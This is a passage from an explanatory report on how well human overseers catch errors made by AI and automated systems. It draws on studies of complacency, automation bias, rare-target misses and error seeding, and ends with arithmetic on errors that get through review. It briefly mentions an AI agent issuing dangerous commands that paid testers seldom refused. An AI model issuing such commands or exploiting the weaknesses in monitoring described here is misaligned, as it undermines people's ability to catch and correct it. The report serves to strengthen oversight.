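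Pennsylvania's hospital reports should be a better source of near misses, since hospitals there have to report incidents that caused no harm as well as those that did. But Patient Safety Authority (2025) found very few reports that named AI as a cause. In most of the reports in its sample that involved AI, the software had detected a problem or been used to try to prevent one, for example by flagging something on a scan that a person had missed. In a few, AI had misread an image, or a new program had sent staff so many notifications that they were slow to identify an urgent finding.

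The agency warns that errors involving AI may be more common than its data suggest. Staff may not know that a device uses AI, or may not mention it. If a clinician follows a wrong recommendation, it may be a long time before anyone discovers the mistake.

Successful oversight may be even less visible. Jones asks whether disregarding an AI recommendation that is wrong for the patient should count as an event, and suggests that many clinicians see this as a normal part of working with AI. Prescribing software logs the alerts that clinicians override, but not which of those alerts were wrong. The agency now asks hospitals to write "AI" and the name of the software in their reports, which will make reports involving AI easier to find. But a doctor who deletes a wrong sentence from an AI-drafted message and sends the rest is unlikely to file a report.

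## How interception rates change with workload, trust and level of automation

Drivers on Volvo's test track avoided the obstacle 72 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. The people, tasks and errors all differed, so comparing the two rates cannot show what makes overseers catch more or fewer errors. That takes experiments that change one condition and keep the others the same. Most of these experiments are older than language models, and many used students and simple simulators, but the participants had much the same job as today's overseers, which was to watch a machine that was usually right.

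### Monitoring with and without other work

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or low for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

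After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated system whose reliability stayed constant caught substantially fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability kept changing. Researchers call this complacency, which means checking a machine less than one should because it seems to be working as usual. Some of the constant systems were unreliable, so people may become complacent about a machine that performs steadily even if it performs poorly.

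When participants had nothing to do except monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on competing work. Checking a dial that the machine already monitors takes time away from steering. An organisation that tests its overseers when they have no other work may measure a catch rate that they never reach on an ordinary day.

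*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, also gives attention a central role. It reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome this. However, in an early simulation of air traffic control, a computer aid did not make people less alert or worse at detecting the conflicts it missed. Interruptions and longer medication lists did not increase automation bias among the medical students in Lyell's study either.

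Even people with only one task tend to miss more occasional signals the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In one simulator experiment, participants did nothing but supervise a partly automated car for 40 minutes. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, and fewer when the researchers made the monitoring more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands in longer sessions, which fits this pattern, although some of them may have just wanted to finish.

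### Missed events and wrong prompts

The experiments on trust more closely resemble checking AI advice. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one with 80 students that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. The students flew eight short simulated flights with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that told them when to respond and how. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could err and that their gauges were always right.

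| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 (implied by the total) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of the same events. They rejected 35 per cent of the wrong instructions. (Skitka's discussion puts their accuracy on the unannounced events at 65 per cent, but that is the share of wrong instructions they followed, so the two figures may have changed places.)

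Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. It prevented about 11 ordinary mistakes per person and caused about six new ones.

The students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Their mistakes were more closely related to believing that the aid was responsible for the monitoring. This belief had a correlation of 0.44 with missing events and 0.66 with following wrong instructions, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Students who thought that the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them, although Skitka's discussion describes this correlation the other way round. The students answered these questions after the flights, so their answers may partly reflect how the flights had gone.

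Professionals make these errors too. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), airline pilots in simulators had error rates of around 55 per cent when they could have checked information that would have revealed the problem.

### Warnings, training and a second person

Skitka ran a second experiment with 144 students to see what might help. Some students flew alone and others in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and another learned that they had to. A third group also learned about the two kinds of automation error and how to avoid them.

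The students rejected 36 per cent of the wrong instructions if they had been told that they could check, 45 per cent if they had been told that they must check, and 57 per cent if they had been taught about the errors. Only the last group did significantly better than the others. None of the training changed the share of unannounced events that the students noticed, which averaged 69 per cent.

This difference makes sense, because a wrong instruction can remind people of the warning, while nothing reminds them when the aid misses an event. If so, training should help more against false statements in an AI draft than against omissions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is compatible with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the best-trained students still followed 43 per cent of the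 wrong instructions. The students also flew soon after the training, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit would have lasted a month.

Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, but this made no detectable difference. Pairs of students also did no better than students working alone, although two people who each notice 69 per cent of events and watch independently should together notice 90 per cent. The pairs may have fallen short because each student relied on the other, or because the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve. Two people confirming a biometric match under the AI Act could likewise do no better than one.

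Seeing an automated system fail can affect overseers more than being warned that it might. In another set of experiments, a failure changed how people treated an automated aid more than a run of good performance did. The effect may not last, since the programmers who checked an agent's code seemed more careful only in the task right after a visible failure.

The same experiments suggest three reasons people follow a wrong instruction. They may not look at all the relevant information. They may look at it and decide that the machine is more likely to be right. Or they may look at the contradiction without taking it in, like the Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it. Telling people to check more addresses only the first of these reasons.

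### When errors become rare

As an AI system improves, its overseers see fewer errors. Psychologists have studied a similar situation in searches for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in a simulated baggage search, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 per cent quadrupled the miss rate.

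Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested how the rarity of cancer affects experts in real work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 together. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports results equivalent to radiologists catching 70 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 88 per cent of the same cancers in the later session, when half the mammograms showed cancer.

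Some of the gap may have other causes, since radiologists in a special session have fewer interruptions and know that someone is studying them. The sample is also small. If a radiologist read each of the 50 cancers once in the clinic, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 30 per cent figure runs from about 18 to 45 per cent.

The rarity effect is among the best replicated findings in this field. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not detectably change. Professionals showed the effect about as strongly as novices, and time limits made no detectable difference.

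A higher threshold can greatly reduce the share of errors caught. If the reviewer in the first worked example kept the same skill but raised the threshold (c) from 0.60 to 1.20, the interception rate would fall from 60 to 36 per cent and the false alarm rate from 7.4 to 2 per cent.

Caruso and colleagues probably overestimate the average shift, because smaller studies found larger shifts and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. In most of the experiments, targets appeared in 2 to 5 per cent of trials, which is rare by laboratory standards. Few experiments tested rates below 1 per cent, although errors in many AI systems may be that rare.

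Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes the misses to hasty answers, which people can often correct if given the chance, as clinicians do when they cancel a wrong-patient order within minutes. But haste cannot be the whole explanation, because forcing people to answer more slowly did not solve the problem in experiments cited in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 members of the public, attributes most of the misses to drifting attention. The explanation affects the choice of remedy, since an undo button would help with hasty answers and a shorter shift might help with drifting attention.

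The chance of spotting a target may depend less on how often targets appear overall than on how often that kind of target appears. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from a mobile phone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of bags, but only 27 per cent of the ultra-rare ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The data cover about 200 million searches, far more than a laboratory could run, but the players had nothing at stake.

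If overseers behave the same way, they will become good at catching the errors their system makes often. Suppose 2 per cent of an AI's reports contain an error, nearly always a wrong date, but one report in 5,000 names the wrong kidney. A reviewer could catch most of the wrong dates, miss most of the wrong kidneys, and still have a high interception rate.

### Fictitious weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners search every day for items that rarely appear. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95 per cent for baggage screening, but that figure is not typical.

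*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes threat image projection, which many countries require airports to use. The software adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. When the screener reports it, the system reveals that the threat was fictitious. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard have to take more training.

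This is error seeding in live work, and it tells the airport exactly how many planted errors there were to catch each month. The weapon exists only on the screen, so nothing dangerous gets on the plane if the screener misses it. This avoids the danger that led AESIA to confine forced errors to test environments. The same design could work for AI outputs that the software can withdraw after the reviewer's decision. For example, if a doctor approved a fictitious insulin dose, the software would always have to withdraw it before the injection.

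Screeners who score well on fictitious threats may not do as well on real ones. They could learn how the inserted pictures look, or which weapons the software tends to use, and their scores would then measure how well they recognise test images.

Laboratory experiments by Becker and colleagues give some support to this concern, although they did not study airports. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and 10 per cent of the ordinary displays contained a T. Some students also saw 50 extra displays that all contained a T, which raised the overall share to 25 per cent, and were told afterwards where it was. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. Students who instead had one block of extra displays, half of them with a T, improved by about as much. Across both groups, the extra displays raised the average time students took to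 decide that no T was there from 2.76 to 2.99 seconds.

In the next experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the extra displays contained one letter more often than the other. The benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Eye tracking showed that the students looked more at items that resembled the letter they had seen most, but did not inspect more items overall.

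Seeding can therefore raise the detection rate as well as measure it, but mainly for errors like the seeded ones. If a hospital seeds only wrong doses, its doctors may watch doses more closely but overlook an allergy missing from the record as often as before. Other methods may work equally well, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

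Caruso and colleagues found that the rarity effect was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Feedback on fictitious threats has the opposite effect, because it reminds people that targets exist. An organisation might therefore do better to tell reviewers which seeded errors they caught or missed than to confirm every correct approval.

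### How much of the task the machine does

The main statistical evidence on the level of automation is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two levels, such as a system that only highlights information and one that also chooses what to do. The analysis used rank correlations, where +1 means performance always improved as automation increased and −1 means it always got worse.

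While the automation worked, people and machine together did better at higher levels of automation, with an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments. When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, they did worse if it had previously done more for them. That correlation was −0.34 across nine experiments, five of which showed a decline. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

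Automation seemed to do the most harm when it went from analysing a situation to choosing the action, for example from diagnosing a patient to recommending a treatment. Across that boundary, the correlation between level of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This result has the most obvious use for designers, but the evidence for it is limited. Six experiments compared automation on both sides of the boundary, and according to the published results only two of them measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from the research group that helped to write the meta-analysis.

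A breakdown also differs from an AI error because people know they have to take over when a machine stops, whereas an overseer has to notice that an output is wrong. One measure in the meta-analysis, how well people understood what was going on, comes closer to error detection because it counts overlooking failures and following wrong advice as signs of poor understanding. Understanding also declined as automation increased, but the correlation was only −0.29 across 11 experiments, two of which found the reverse.

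*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared full automation of a simulated weapons task with partial automation, in which the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task when they made the final decision. Faster responses should help people intercept errors in time, but the experiment did not measure how many wrong targets the pilots would have refused.

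Some researchers doubt that such experiments can predict what happens in a real control room. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from data on simple tasks. They were responding to Kaber, another automation researcher, who had pointed to inconsistent results across experiments. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off and argues that adjusting the model can address some of Kaber's concerns.

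The critics make a strong case that a correlation of −0.34 across nine experiments with different tasks is too weak to predict how many more errors a hospital's doctors will miss if software starts to recommend treatments. The correlation is still a reason for the hospital to measure the rate of missed errors again after the change.

### Whether overseers lose their skill

All of these effects can appear within an hour. Skill loss is slower, and Mitchell and colleagues expect it in people who supervise agents instead of doing the work. The World Economic Forum article extends the argument to other uses of AI. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may get worse at noticing what a draft has left out. As the system improves, it takes over more of the work and the lawyer gets less practice.

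The argument is plausible, but the article does not measure skill loss. It cites Anthropic's index of AI use, which shows heavy use in skilled work such as software development. Anthropic declines to predict that people will lose their skills as a result.

To measure lost skill, researchers would have to test how well people work without AI before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with similar people who had not used it. They would also have to test whether people caught fewer AI errors afterwards, because someone can get slower at writing contracts and stay just as good at finding mistakes in them.

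Overseers can also fall behind the AI without losing any skill. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65 per cent correctly, while the leading model in 2026 scores about 94 per cent. A reviewer who disagrees with such a model on such a question will usually be wrong. Practice without the AI would help a rusty reviewer, but it would not close this gap. Reviewers who know less than the model need another way to check its answers, such as a test, a measurement or an original record.

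### When fewer errors make up for weaker checking

If overseers catch a smaller share of errors as AI improves, a better system could in principle let more errors through. Whether it does depends on how much each number changes:

residual error = error rate × (1 − interception rate)

| AI errors per 10,000 outputs | Interception rate | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% | 300 |
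| 100 | 30% | 70 |
| 500 | 30% | 350 |

Suppose the first row describes the old system. In the second row, the new system makes a tenth as many errors, and fewer get through even though people catch less than half the share they used to. In the third row, the new system only halves the errors, and more get through than before. In general, the new system leaves fewer errors if:

new error rate ÷ old error rate < (1 − old interception rate) ÷ (1 − new interception rate)

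When interception falls from 70 to 30 per cent, the new system leaves fewer uncaught errors only if its error rate is below 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43, times the old one's. If the old system made 1,000 errors per 10,000 outputs, the new one has to make fewer than about 430. If it makes fewer than 300, it leaves fewer errors than the old one even if nobody reviews its work.

The rarity effect on its own seems far too small to cancel out an improvement in the AI. In the simulated baggage search, targets became 50 times rarer and the miss rate quadrupled, so the number of missed targets still fell by 92 per cent. In the breast screening study, cancer was roughly 100 times rarer in the clinic than in the session where half of the mammograms showed cancer, but the miss rate was only two and a half times as high.

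A reversal is more likely when the system improves a little and the organisation changes the overseer's job a lot. A company might halve its AI's error rate and then give each reviewer three times as many outputs, or let the system act before anyone approves. If the interception rate then falls from 70 to 30 per cent, the result is the one shown in the third row of the table.

This arithmetic treats all errors as equally harmful. When the number of errors that get through falls from 300 to 70, total harm still rises if the average remaining error is more than 4.3 times as harmful as before. Similarly, the aid in Skitka's first experiment reduced total harm unless the average mistake it caused was more than 1.8 times as harmful as the average one it prevented.

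The average harm could well rise, because developers may remove the common, simple errors first. Suppose the old system made 1,000 errors per 10,000 outputs, ten of them potentially lethal, and reviewers caught 70 per cent of each kind. The new system makes only 100 errors, including the same ten potentially lethal ones, and reviewers now catch 30 per cent of each kind. The number of errors that get through falls from 300 to 70, but the number of potentially lethal ones rises from three to seven.

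Reviewers could in principle make up for this by objecting more readily, which makes sense when errors are more harmful, but they have reason to object less readily when errors are rarer. When the error rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent, the odds that an output is correct rise 11-fold, from 9:1 to 99:1. A reviewer should then let more outputs pass, unless the harm from a missed error has also risen at least 11-fold relative to the harm from a false alarm.

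People do not seem to make this adjustment well on their own. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rarity affected people's searches more than reward did when the two conflicted. People still found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. An organisation could apply this by planting the most harmful kinds of error more often than they naturally occur and scoring reviewers separately on them.
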